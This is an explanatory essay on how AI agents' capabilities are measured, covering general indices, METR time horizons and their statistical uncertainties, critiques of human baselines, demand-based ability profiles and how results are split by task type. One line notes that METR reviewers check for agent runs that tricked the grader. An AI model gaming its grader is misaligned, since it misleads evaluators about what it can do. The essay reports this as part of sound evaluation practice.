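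A single score also can't rank people and models correctly on every test. Most people solve nearly all the abstract puzzles in a benchmark such as ARC-AGI but do little better than guessing on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many models do well on the science questions but poorly on the puzzles.

A September 2026 extension of Epoch's index deals with this by giving every test-taker, human or machine, four scores: abstract puzzle-solving ("fluid intelligence"), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and performance on older question-answering tests. It predicts held-out results much better than a version with one score.

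The evidence for exactly four axes is weaker. Only 6% of the table's cells had scores, and repeated runs of the analysis settled on different axes until two assumptions were added: that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at everything, and that each new model in a family tends to improve on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently on the agentic axis. The tests that best define the question-answering axis have no results for models released after mid-2024, so that axis may reflect the age of the tests as much as a distinct skill. The extension is good evidence that one axis is too few when people are scored alongside models, but only weak evidence for any particular set of axes.

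### One deep ability or many trained ones

Correlations don't explain why models improve at everything together. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds, either of which would produce a large first component. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities that each take separate work, and developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all.

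In the deep world, scores on an unusual task that no developer has worked on should follow the general index from the start. In the contingent world, they should have little relation to the index until developers notice the task and start training for it.

An intermediate possibility is Godfrey Thomson's 1916 theory of human intelligence, which Krakauer mentions. In this theory, each test draws on many small abilities, and any two tests share some of them. Scores then correlate even though no single ability underlies them all. Scores on an unusual task would correlate with the index to the extent that the task used the same small abilities as familiar tasks, so a moderate correlation would not settle the matter.

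Epoch takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialized training data is stronger evidence, since they would have less need for such data if one ability determined performance on every task. But training on one specialty might still help with others, so this evidence isn't decisive.

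A direct test needs an unusual task, but outsiders don't know what was in the training data. Epoch AI has built some candidates. *Chess Puzzles* uses 100 newly generated positions, although chess itself is familiar to models that learned from the internet. *Mystery Game Puzzles* keeps the game secret, which makes it difficult to train for. A third benchmark is based on the game Earthborne Rangers, and its results are plotted against the scores predicted from Epoch AI's general index. Large departures from the predictions would be evidence for the contingent world. A close fit would be harder to interpret, because developers may already train their models on many other games.

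In the deep world, the agent with the best general score is a safe choice for a buyer with unusual work, but in the contingent world that score may be almost useless for predicting how well the agent will do the work.

### Where one number works and where it fails

A single score is best used for tracking long-run trends. Individual benchmarks saturate within a few years, while a general index can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. The link between score and release date is a nuisance when comparing models of the same age, but here it is what we want to measure. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023 and that the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. This kind of finding holds whether progress on many fronts came from one ability or from fifty separate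 projects.

A single score is also enough to shorten a list of agents. An agent that scores far below the others on a broad index is probably worse at most kinds of work, so a buyer can usually drop it without testing it. Specialists are the exception. Epoch AI warns that highly specialized models may score low on its index despite being very capable in their own field, and it now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity alongside the general one.

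A general score is a poor substitute for results on the work itself when making the final choice between close competitors. Shi and colleagues hid half of each agent's benchmark scores and predicted them from the rest. The typical error was 6 points, but it was 20 points on FinanceAgent, a benchmark of financial research, and 22 on one where agents reproduce code from research papers. FinanceAgent has 50 questions, which each agent attempted three times, so luck from run to run would explain only about 4 of the 20 points. Some of the rest may be due to having just 16 agents to learn from. Even so, picking an agent by general score would be much riskier for a bank than for a company that wanted routine bug fixes, where the same method's error was under half a point.

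A general score also ranks agents without giving their success rates. Epoch can convert its index into an expected percentage on a benchmark only because it has fitted a curve to other models' results on that benchmark. A company with a new kind of task has no such curve, so it may know that one agent is probably better than another but not whether either will succeed 30% or 90% of the time.

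## Scores by task difficulty and the time horizon

A success rate for each level of difficulty would be more useful to such a company, if it could place its own tasks on the scale. The time horizon is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. It measures length by how long a skilled person takes, so its scale doesn't depend on a benchmark. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR's graph of time horizons against model release dates has become one of the best-known charts in AI.

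### From human times to a success curve

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them on its tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Where METR has too few usable times, it relies on an expert's estimate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR did this for 29% of tasks.

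METR then runs the agent several times on each task and records whether each run passed. The suite it used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, lasting from about a second to 30 hours. Reviewers check for runs that tricked the grader.

The last step is to fit a logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the task's length, and h and b are fitted separately for each agent. The chance of success is 50% when t equals h, so h is the horizon. The slope b describes how fast the odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. This is the Rasch model with log₂ h as the agent's ability and log₂ t as the task's difficulty, except that the difficulty comes from timing people rather than from the agents' results, and b can differ between agents.

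An eight-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and when agents succeed, they are typically several times faster. A developer can't reach a long horizon by stringing short tasks together, because METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

### Dependability below the horizon

For an 80% chance of success, the odds have to be 4 to 1, so b(log₂ h − log₂ t) has to equal ln 4, or about 1.386. Solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

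t = h / 2^(1.386 / b)

Take two agents that both have a 50% horizon of eight hours. If b is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 1.6 hours. If b is 1.2, it is about 3.6 hours. The curves predict these success rates:

| Length of task for a person | b = 0.6 | b = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 95% | 99.8% |
| 1 hour | 86% | 97% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 32 hours | 23% | 8% |

On one-hour tasks, the first agent fails about five times as often as the second. A company that wants to hand over routine work without checking it should choose the second. But the first is better at tasks longer than eight hours, so it might suit a researcher who can tolerate many failures for an occasional success on a hard problem.

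Real slopes can be shallower than either of these. Ord (2025) notes in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%, which implies a slope of about 0.7. For Claude Opus 4.6, released a year later, the figures were about 12 hours and 70 minutes, which implies a slope of 0.4.

METR (2026) explains in a note on its modeling assumptions that a few failures on very easy tasks can flatten the whole curve, because the logistic formula gives such failures almost no probability. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The original horizons therefore don't show that Opus 4.6 was less dependable for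 its level.

METR predicted results on unseen families of tasks better when it gave all models the same slope than when it gave each model its own. Nguyen and Fithian found the same on 11 of their 12 measures. So agents with equal horizons could differ as much as the two in the table, but METR's data are too noisy to show reliably which ones do. If the slopes are equal, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon and ranks the agents in the same order.

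A 50% success rate can also arise in different ways. METR reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always passed about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the mixed third were coin flips, a second attempt would raise the chance of at least one success from 50% to only 58%, compared with 75% if every task were a coin flip. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole dataset, where 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all passes or all failures. A model based on length alone predicts about 60%. Factors other than length must therefore account for much of the difference between the tasks an agent can do and those it can't.

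Ord considered a simpler curve, in which the agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. Its success rate on a task that takes a human t minutes is then P = 2^(−t/h), where the half-life h is its 50% horizon, and its 80% horizon is always 32% of h. That predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, not far from the measured 15. On a set of mathematical programming puzzles, *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found that the two curves ranked models almost identically and gave horizons of similar size.

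A good fit doesn't show that agents fail at a constant rate during a task, because the curve compares different tasks. The first hour of an eight-hour task may be very different from a one-hour task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) calls this an empirical question that has to be settled before horizon data can be used to draw conclusions about failure within a task.

The choice of curve matters most to users who need near-certain success. If the 50% horizon is eight hours, the 99% horizon is 7 minutes under the half-life model, but 2 or 34 minutes under the logistic curves in the table. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

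### Why the intervals widen for long tasks

By early 2026, METR's task suite was almost too easy to measure the best agents. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. Of the suite's 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time.

The fit can locate the 50% point only if there are tasks on both sides of it, including plenty that the agent usually fails. With no tasks longer than 30 hours and few failures among the longest ones, the data hardly rule out a very high horizon. METR calculates its intervals by randomly resampling the task families, tasks and attempts and refitting the curve each time. When there are few long tasks, leaving out one or two of them can move the 50% point by hours. Removing the tasks that METR had made public,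 about 15% of the suite, cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to a little over 7, mostly because of a handful of AI research tasks. METR (2026) reports that the intervals for recent models became significantly tighter when it raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

Few of those 31 tasks have reliable lengths. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) counts only five with measured human times. METR judges that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, so a task rated at 16 hours could plausibly take anywhere from 4 to 64 hours. A single timed attempt is usually within a factor of three, and averaging several attempts reduces the error further.

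METR's published intervals treat all these lengths as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) added the uncertainty in human times, and the intervals widened by 14%. This modest increase suggests that the shortage of long tasks is the larger problem.

Errors in human times can also bias the horizon. The tasks rated longest are the most likely to have had their times overestimated, just as the top scorers on a noisy exam are likely to have been lucky. METR's rough correction for this would lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%. But METR also ignores failed human attempts, and the people who failed would presumably have needed longer. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, accounting for these failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The two corrections are similar in size and opposite in direction, but they may not cancel out.

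### METR's results of November 2026

Many of METR's new tasks, called TH2, would take people far longer than those in the old suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on the new tasks with checkable answers. It estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, compared with about seven months in the original paper. The new rate amounts to about tenfold growth each year, rather than roughly threefold.

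On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested, but they did worse on tasks that called for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff did not consider any of them useful. This result is hard to interpret without knowing how often the staff would find an outside contractor's evaluation useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

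One likely reason for the difference is reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts. It works best when a program can check the answer immediately. A choice of research direction can't be checked this way, since it may take months to learn whether it was good. Epoch AI similarly warns that its evidence for accelerating progress comes mostly from programming and mathematics. The doubling time of 3.6 months therefore applies to work with quick, automatic checks. The models METR tested are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but a time horizon can't measure how fast without a definition of success.

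### What "ten times longer" means

On METR's graph, any tenfold increase in the horizon covers the same vertical distance. Equal distances may not mean equal gains in ability, though they can seem to because the logistic formula assumes that every doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty.

Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced log₂ t in the formula with a spline, a flexible curve whose steepness can vary, and required that it never fall. They used the same curve for all 26 models. A fuller version also gave each task its own difficulty and allowed related tasks to be hard or easy together.

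The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, a task that takes a person 20 minutes was hardly harder for the models than one that takes 3 minutes. Where the curve is flat, a small gain in ability moves the 50% point a long way, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

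Part of the reason may be how people spend their time on short tasks. METR watched recordings of its human testers and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Differences in length between short tasks may therefore partly reflect how long the instructions are. Nguyen and Fithian don't test this explanation.

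When fitted on some task families and scored on others, the spline predicted better than the straight line on all 12 measures, though the gain came largely from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the two methods gave nearly the same curves. The re-analysis therefore changes how we should interpret the progress of several years ago more than it changes recent horizons. The exponential trend still holds, because it describes task lengths, whether or not each doubling was equally hard to achieve.

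No one knows whether difficulty for agents will keep rising at the same rate over the next tenfold increase in task length, from 27 hours to 270. The rise could flatten out again or become steeper. A forecaster who extends the line can predict the length of the tasks that agents will complete, but not how much more capable they will have to be.

### Human time and IRT difficulty

IRT estimates each task's difficulty from the agents' results alone, so it can be used to check human time as a measure of difficulty. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) fitted an IRT model to results from METR's original 170 tasks and four other benchmarks, then compared the difficulties of METR's tasks with their human times. Difficulty explained 81% of the variance in the logarithm of human time, and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time.

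The relationship is strong, but the tasks range from a few seconds to many hours, and almost any sensible measure of difficulty would separate a one-second task from a one-day task. Agreement is harder to achieve over a narrower range, as the flat stretch shows.

Liu and colleagues then used the relationship in reverse to estimate how long people would need for tasks on other benchmarks. On Cybench, a set of problems from hacking competitions, the estimates explained 45% of the variance in the recorded human times, and 92% of the estimates were within a factor of two. The comparison left out problems that no model had solved. Liu and colleagues also estimated time horizons without timing anyone, and found that the horizon doubled about every six months and was roughly two hours for the best models of 2025.

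The method could save a lot of money, since timing people is expensive. But it relies on human time being a good measure of difficulty on a new benchmark, so it can't be used to test whether that is true. If people can solve a visual puzzle in a minute and agents nearly always fail it, the method will estimate that the puzzle takes people many hours.

Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the abilities from their own IRT model, which allows for the flat stretch, to fit METR's horizons. The rescaled abilities were almost identical to the horizons (R² = 0.996). METR's graph may therefore be a better record of general ability on software tasks than of the exact task lengths on its axis.

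### Criticism of the human baselines

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the data on human times are too poor to support any conclusion. METR recruited its testers mainly through its employees' professional networks and had only about three successful attempts per task in its main set of software problems. It paid the testers by the hour, with bonuses for speed that most could not expect to win. The testers were also new to the code. When METR tried some problems from its own software, the engineers who maintained it were 5 to 18 times faster than the outside testers.

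METR accepts the last point and advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. For a company whose staff know their own code well, the published horizons are much too long. But if every task's length were overestimated by the same factor, the trend would only shift later, with the same doubling time. With a doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 5 would shift it by about 8 months and a factor of 18 by about 15 months.

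Witkin replies that the errors are probably not uniform. Experts might save far more time on long tasks than on short ones, in which case progress would be slower than it looks. For example, if each tenfold increase in measured length were really fivefold, a doubling time of 3.6 months would become 5.2 months.

This is the most serious of Witkin's objections, and the evidence so far doesn't settle it. In ErnestScribbler's re-analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, even when the horizons moved by a factor of more than two. But that analysis could not test whether more skilled people had taken the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time. This bias would run in the opposite direction to the one Witkin suspects. It would make long tasks look shorter than they are, so real progress would be faster than the graph shows.

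Witkin also suspects that models had seen some of the tasks in training, since up to a third of the main set had public solutions. This is less worrying because most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5% to 10% when METR excluded the public tasks. Opus 4.6 was the exception, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

The criticism is a good reason to distrust any particular number of hours, but it doesn't justify Witkin's conclusion that the graph should be abandoned. Errors in the human times can't explain why newer models keep passing tasks that older ones failed, and IRT analyses show similar progress without using human times to measure ability.

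### Whether human time measures difficulty for an agent

Human time is a good measure of difficulty across a wide range of software tasks, but a poor one for comparing two tasks of similar length, and it can fail entirely in other fields. Ord points out that AI models fail some spatial puzzles that people solve in seconds, yet quickly do other work that would take a person extremely long. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that human time was only weakly related to success on questions about videos, and a study by Mertens and colleagues that found a weak relationship across a broad range of paid work. In such fields a fitted curve will still cross 50% somewhere, but the crossing point is of little use for predicting which tasks the agent can do.

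Where the measure works, horizons vary widely between fields. METR found similar exponential growth in several other fields but at very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. A bank can't assume that an agent with a 27-hour horizon on software tasks has a similar horizon in financial analysis.

Even research work inside AI companies may differ greatly from METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the 80% horizons that OpenAI and Google reported for their internal work with METR-style horizons for models of the same ability. The METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios deserve little weight, because the METR-style horizons were extrapolated from Epoch AI's general index rather than measured, and 80% horizons are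 sensitive to the choice of curve. Still, a factor of 33 is too large to dismiss as noise. METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and its testers lack the background knowledge that makes a company's own staff fast.

Human time may also stop making sense as a measure for very long tasks. Cotra observes that an hour of debugging is very hard to split between several people, but a month-long project divides naturally into parts. If most such projects are collections of shorter tasks, an agent that can reliably do 80 hours of work might handle projects of almost any length, and its time horizon would rise sharply without a matching gain in ability. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. One of her colleagues has proposed instead measuring how long a large team would need, so that work that divides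 easily would count as short and work that has to be done in sequence would count as long.

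## Scores by task type and by what a task demands

Two tasks that take a person equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent, so evaluators also sort tasks by kind. A category is useful if an agent's chance of success is similar on tasks inside it and different on tasks outside it, and if a user can tell whether a new task belongs to it before the agent attempts the task. "Tasks this agent fails" meets the first condition but not the second, because a user can't tell which tasks belong to it until the agent has tried them.

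Evaluations usually group tasks by domain, or subject area, because it is easy to recognize. But tasks in the same domain can demand different things of an agent. One email task might be to draft a short reply, while another requires the agent to check a calendar, repair a corrupted booking and then write to everyone affected.

### Domain against complexity

Long, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LiveClawBench*, compared domain with a more direct description of what makes a task hard. They tested 17 agents on 134 tasks for personal assistants, spread over ten domains and 22 simulated services. While building the benchmark, they labeled each task with whichever of six complexity factors applied:

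- The agent has to reconcile information from several services.
- The starting data is corrupted or incomplete.
- The user leaves part of the goal unstated.
- The agent has to update lasting records and keep them consistent.
- Conditions change while the agent is working.
- The agent has to check that its actions still had the intended effect after such a change.

For each agent, they calculated how much of the variation in its scores from task to task each set of labels could explain. Where the two overlapped, they divided the shared part between them. These are the averages for agents grouped by overall score:

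| Agents | Domain | Complexity factors | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five | 9.6% | 18.6% | 71.8% |
| Middle six | 12.9% | 21.1% | 66.0% |
| Bottom six | 17.7% | 16.1% | 66.2% |

Even meaningless labels explain some variation by chance. Sorting 134 tasks at random into ten groups would explain about 7% on average, and six random yes-or-no labels would explain about 4.5%. For the top agents, domain explained little more than expected by chance, while complexity explained clearly more. Domain mattered more for the weakest agents, perhaps because they lack basic competence in some domains.

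Neither set of labels explains most of the variation in scores, and luck can't account for much of the rest. The top agent, built on Kimi-K2.7-Code, passed 51.5% of the tasks in all three runs and failed 29.1% in all three, so its results differed between runs on only about a fifth of the tasks. Most of the unexplained variation must come from stable features of the tasks that the labels miss.

Complexity also explains scores better than domain partly because of the benchmark's design. Long and colleagues built the tasks around these six factors, so the tasks differ a lot in complexity. Domain might easily explain more in a set of equally complex tasks from medicine, law and accounting.

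A factor's share of the variation also does not show how much it matters to a particular user. Agents scored 11.6 points lower on tasks that involved several services and 20.6 points lower on tasks where they had to recheck the outcome after a change. If half of all tasks had the first factor and 5% had the second, the first would explain more of the variation because it is more common. The second should still matter more to a user whose work often changes midway, although its estimate is based on few tasks.

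These drops can't be added together. Tasks with two factors scored 18 to 24 points below tasks with none, whereas adding the separate drops for an unstated goal (17.4 points) and for involving several services gives 29 points. One likely reason is that many tasks have more than one factor, so the drop measured for one factor includes some of the effect of others.

A category can also predict success well without helping anyone choose an agent. Scores fell by 21 points for the top agents, 24 for the middle group and 18 for the bottom group when tasks went from no complexity factors to two. The top group stayed ahead on both simple and complex tasks, so a buyer would choose from it either way.

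### Rating how much a task demands

Scores by domain are also hard to compare because the tasks in one domain may be easier than those in another, as Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond the high score*. An agent that passes 30% of tasks in one domain and 80% in another isn't necessarily better at the second. Comparing its ability in the two domains requires a measure of difficulty that applies to both.

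In demand annotation, annotators rate how much of each ability a task requires, and evaluators then estimate how much of each ability an agent has. The resulting ability profile lists the agent's level for each ability on the same scale as the demands.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* to create ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), a set of 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks. A language model rated every question on 18 scales. Each scale has a rubric that describes the levels from 0 to "5 or more" and gives three examples of each level. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge.

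For example, in a well-known puzzle, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the solver must say where Sally will look for it. The puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds but 0 for quantitative reasoning.

The other two scales, atypicality and volume, measure things that affect the result without requiring a different ability. A model may have memorized the answer to a very typical question. Ten easy additions demand no more mathematical ability than one, but a model that gets each right 95% of the time will get all ten right about 60% of the time.

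Evaluators plot a model's success rate against the demand level on each scale, and the model's ability is the level where the curve crosses 50%. This is similar to how the time horizon is calculated, but it produces 18 numbers, one per scale, and doesn't require human completion times. It also doesn't require results from other models, unlike IRT, where a task's estimated difficulty depends on which models have attempted it.

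Zhou and colleagues give an example of how to use a profile. Suppose a model's levels on four abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because its second ability falls two levels short, which a success rate by domain could not show.

Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to examine the benchmarks, and found that many lack questions at some levels of the ability they are supposed to measure, or also demand other abilities. If a reasoning test also demands knowledge, a low score might reflect missing knowledge.

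### How well demands predict results

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical model, called an assessor, to predict whether a language model would pass a given question, using the demand ratings and the language model's past results as training data. They recommend this over comparing the demands with the profile directly. Across 15 language models, the assessors outperformed predictors that worked from the question's text, especially on tasks and benchmarks left out of training.

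Zhou and colleagues suggest using such predictions to send each question to a suitable model, or to reject questions that could lead to harm or high costs.

A company might let an agent work unsupervised only where its predicted chance of success is 95%. This is safe only if the assessor is well calibrated, meaning that about 95% of those attempts succeed. But Zhou and colleagues tested language models on written questions, and a profile based on such questions may not predict how well an agent performs over a hundred steps.

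### Measurement layouts

Most tasks require several abilities at once, so a profile needs a rule for combining them. Measurement layouts are statistical models that state this rule explicitly. Evaluators first use them to infer an agent's abilities from its results and the tasks' demands, then to predict its success on new tasks. They are closely related to the Rasch model, but each task can have several difficulties, which people or language models rate in advance.

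Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, define an agent's margin on each ability as its level minus the task's demand:

mₖ = cₖ − Dₖ

Abilities that the task does not require drop out. The model combines the remaining margins into one number, M, and predicts

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + M)))

where a is a constant.

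Suppose a task requires knowledge and planning, and an agent is 3 levels above the demand for knowledge but 1 level below the demand for planning. Take a to be 0. If strengths make up for weaknesses, M is the average margin, 1, and the predicted chance of success is 73%. If the weakest ability decides everything, M is −1 and the chance is 27%. Prunty and colleagues use a compromise that leans toward the weakest ability:

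M = −ln(average of exp(−mₖ))

This gives about −0.32, or a 42% chance. The same profile and task can therefore lead to very different predictions, depending on which rule the evaluator chooses.

Prunty and colleagues used a simulation to help choose their rule. They invented 20 agents with known abilities, simulated their answers to a large set of questions, and checked whether the method could recover the abilities from those answers. Under the compromise rule, the correlation between true and recovered values averaged 0.84 over eight abilities, and the lowest was 0.76. But the simulated agents followed the same rule that the method assumed, so the test shows only that the calculation works if the rule is right. They leave the question of whether real systems follow the rule to future work.

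The simulation also showed that one agent's results are a better guide to its relative strengths and weaknesses than to its overall level. If every ability goes up by 1 and the constant goes down by 1, the predictions stay the same, so the results alone can't separate the two. When each agent had its own constant, the method still recovered the agents' relative strengths and weaknesses well, but the correlation for their overall level was only 0.12. It rose to 0.98 when all the agents shared one constant.

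### Matching profiles to work

In the same study, published in August 2026, Prunty and colleagues tried to match AI systems to jobs. They started with 18 abilities and had two language models rate the demands of about 19,500 questions. The two models' ratings hardly matched for two abilities, including attention, so the team dropped both abilities. It then merged the other 16 into eight groups, because questions that demanded one ability in a group usually demanded the others too.

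They also surveyed 410 employees in six types of job. Each employee chose their five most important work activities from a list of 18, such as researching and building rapport, and then divided 100 points among the five abilities that mattered most for each activity. A system's suitability for an activity was the average of its ability levels, weighted by these points.

Of six systems from Google and OpenAI, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most suitable for all 18 activities, and Gemini 3 Flash was always second. The order of the other four varied slightly by activity. For example, GPT-4o mini ranked third for building rapport. A buyer choosing among these six would have made the same choice using a single overall score, partly because employees weighted abilities similarly across most activities, with planning, language and memory near the top.

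Prunty and colleagues also used the scores to rank activities. In one company, communicating and researching were the best candidates for AI, while AI looked weak at problem solving. Ranking activities is riskier than ranking systems, because level 4 in planning may not be as hard to reach as level 4 in language. If the planning rubric rated every question one level higher, every system's measured planning ability would also rise by about one level. Activities that rely on planning would then look more suitable for AI, even though neither the systems nor the work had changed. The order of the systems within each activity would stay the same.

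The employees also rated importance, which is different from demand. Language may be essential to a receptionist's work even if every system has the level of language the work needs. Suitability scores can therefore rank the options but can't estimate the chance of success.

The study profiled models without scaffolds, which is its most serious limit for anyone choosing an agent. Prunty and colleagues note that software can make up for a model's weaknesses. On average, the six systems were weakest at object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of view, but a program that tracks background processes largely removes the need for it. The questions also included little long-term planning or interactive tool use, which are central to an agent's work.

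### Profiles of agents in two contests

The Concordia contest, in which agents negotiated and cooperated in simulated social situations, is a more direct test. All teams used the same small language model, Gemma 2, so the agents differed only in their scaffolds. Before the contest, the organizers tagged each situation with the social abilities they thought it required, such as negotiation or persuasion. Smith and colleagues then fitted measurement layouts to part of each agent's results and tried to predict the rest.

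The layouts predicted about as well as ordinary linear regression and less well than XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. For most agents, using the tags, the type of situation and the agent's role gave better predictions than using the agent's average alone, but for some, all three methods did worse than predicting the average. Smith and colleagues published profiles only for agents where the layout explained at least 35% of the variance in the held-out results. This was a sensible precaution, but the published profiles therefore make the method look more dependable than it was.

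Even a profile that predicts well may have the wrong labels. There were only five types of situation, and the tags "coordination", "hidden information" and "social networks" all applied to only one of them, in which friends choose a pub. If an agent did badly there, we can't tell from the data whether it was poor at coordinating, at dealing with hidden information or only at that particular situation. To separate two abilities, a test needs tasks that demand one without the other.

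A profile was more revealing in the earlier Melting Pot contest, which was meant to test cooperation. In it, 23 teams entered groups of agents in simulated social environments. Tešić and colleagues found that the top entries were especially likely to score well in scenarios that did not require cooperation. The organizers reported that the winner had used hard-coded behavior designed for particular environments. Some lower-ranked entries had stronger cooperative abilities, so the ranking was a misleading measure of cooperation.

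Tešić and colleagues argue that the patterns learned by flexible methods such as XGBoost depend on the mix of tasks in the training data, whereas an ability should stay the same when the mix changes. Such a method may also predict that an agent does well on easy and hard tasks but badly on those in between, which is unlikely for a real ability. These are good reasons to prefer layouts for explaining failures, even if XGBoost predicts better. A user who only needs to know whether the agent will succeed on familiar kinds of task is better served by whichever method predicts best.

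### The cost of splitting a test

Splitting a test into more task types leaves fewer tasks in each. Fifty tasks divided among eight types leave about six per type. At a 50% success rate, the standard error is √(0.25/50), or 7 points, for the whole test, but √(0.25/6), or 20 points, for one type. The test would need 400 tasks to bring the error for every type down to 7 points.

With so few tasks per type, an agent whose true success rate is 50% on all eight types will look like a specialist, scoring on average about 78% on its best type and 22% on its worst. Repeating each task several times helps only a little when most tasks have the same result every time, as in *LiveClawBench*.

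Partial pooling is the standard remedy. It moves each type's result toward the overall success rate, and moves it further when there are fewer tasks of that type:

estimate = (passes + m × overall rate) / (tasks + m)

Here m is the number of tasks that the overall rate counts as. Suppose an agent passes 5 of 6 tasks of one type and 55% of tasks overall, and m is 10. The estimate is (5 + 5.5)/16, or 66%, instead of the raw 83%. If the agent had passed 50 of 60 tasks of that type, the estimate would be 79%, because the type's own results would outweigh the overall rate.

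The right value of m depends on how much the agent's true success rates vary between types. If they have a standard deviation of s around an overall rate p, then m = p(1 − p)/s² − 1. For the agent that passed 5 of 6:

| Standard deviation between types | m | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 98 | 57% |
| 15 points | 10 | 66% |
| 25 points | 3 | 74% |

Evaluators can estimate s from the results. If the measured rates for the eight types have a standard deviation of 25 points, and chance alone would produce 20, the true standard deviation is about √(25² − 20²), or 15 points. Eight types are too few to estimate this precisely, so using results from several agents is better.

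Partial pooling makes the estimates more accurate on average, but it underrates an agent on the task types where the agent is exceptionally good. A buyer can usually accept this, but a safety evaluator looking for a single dangerous skill should run more tasks that test for it rather than rely on the pooled estimate.

Demand ratings offer another way to reduce the drawbacks of splitting. Six yes-or-no factors can combine in 64 ways, and 134 tasks are too few to cover them all properly. But if each factor lowers the score by a fixed amount, evaluators need to estimate only six drops and a starting level, and every task helps to estimate all of them. This assumes that the effects add up, which the overlapping drops in *LiveClawBench* do not confirm.

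### Who chooses the categories

No list of abilities is neutral. ADeLe's scales draw on research into human and animal minds as well as AI. In a supplement to the 2026 *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that all such classifications reflect a culture, partly because people have to be able to understand them.

The best categories also depend on what the user can do about the results. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) proposes five scores based on how an agent behaves during a run. Four correspond to parts of the scaffold (control flow, memory, tools and planning), and the fifth measures whether the agent monitors its own progress. A developer could use a low memory score to decide what to repair. These scores don't give a buyer categories to recognize in a new task before any agent has run, which a buyer needs. Upreti and colleagues have not yet tested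 whether their score profiles predict failures in use.

Choosing categories after seeing the results is a more serious problem than choosing imperfect ones. Suppose a company compares its agent with an equally good rival on 20 separate types of task, and calls a difference significant if chance would produce one that large only 5% of the time. It has a 64% chance of finding a significant difference on at least one type. If the company advertises only the types on which its agent leads, it can give the false impression that its agent is better, even if every number it publishes is correct.

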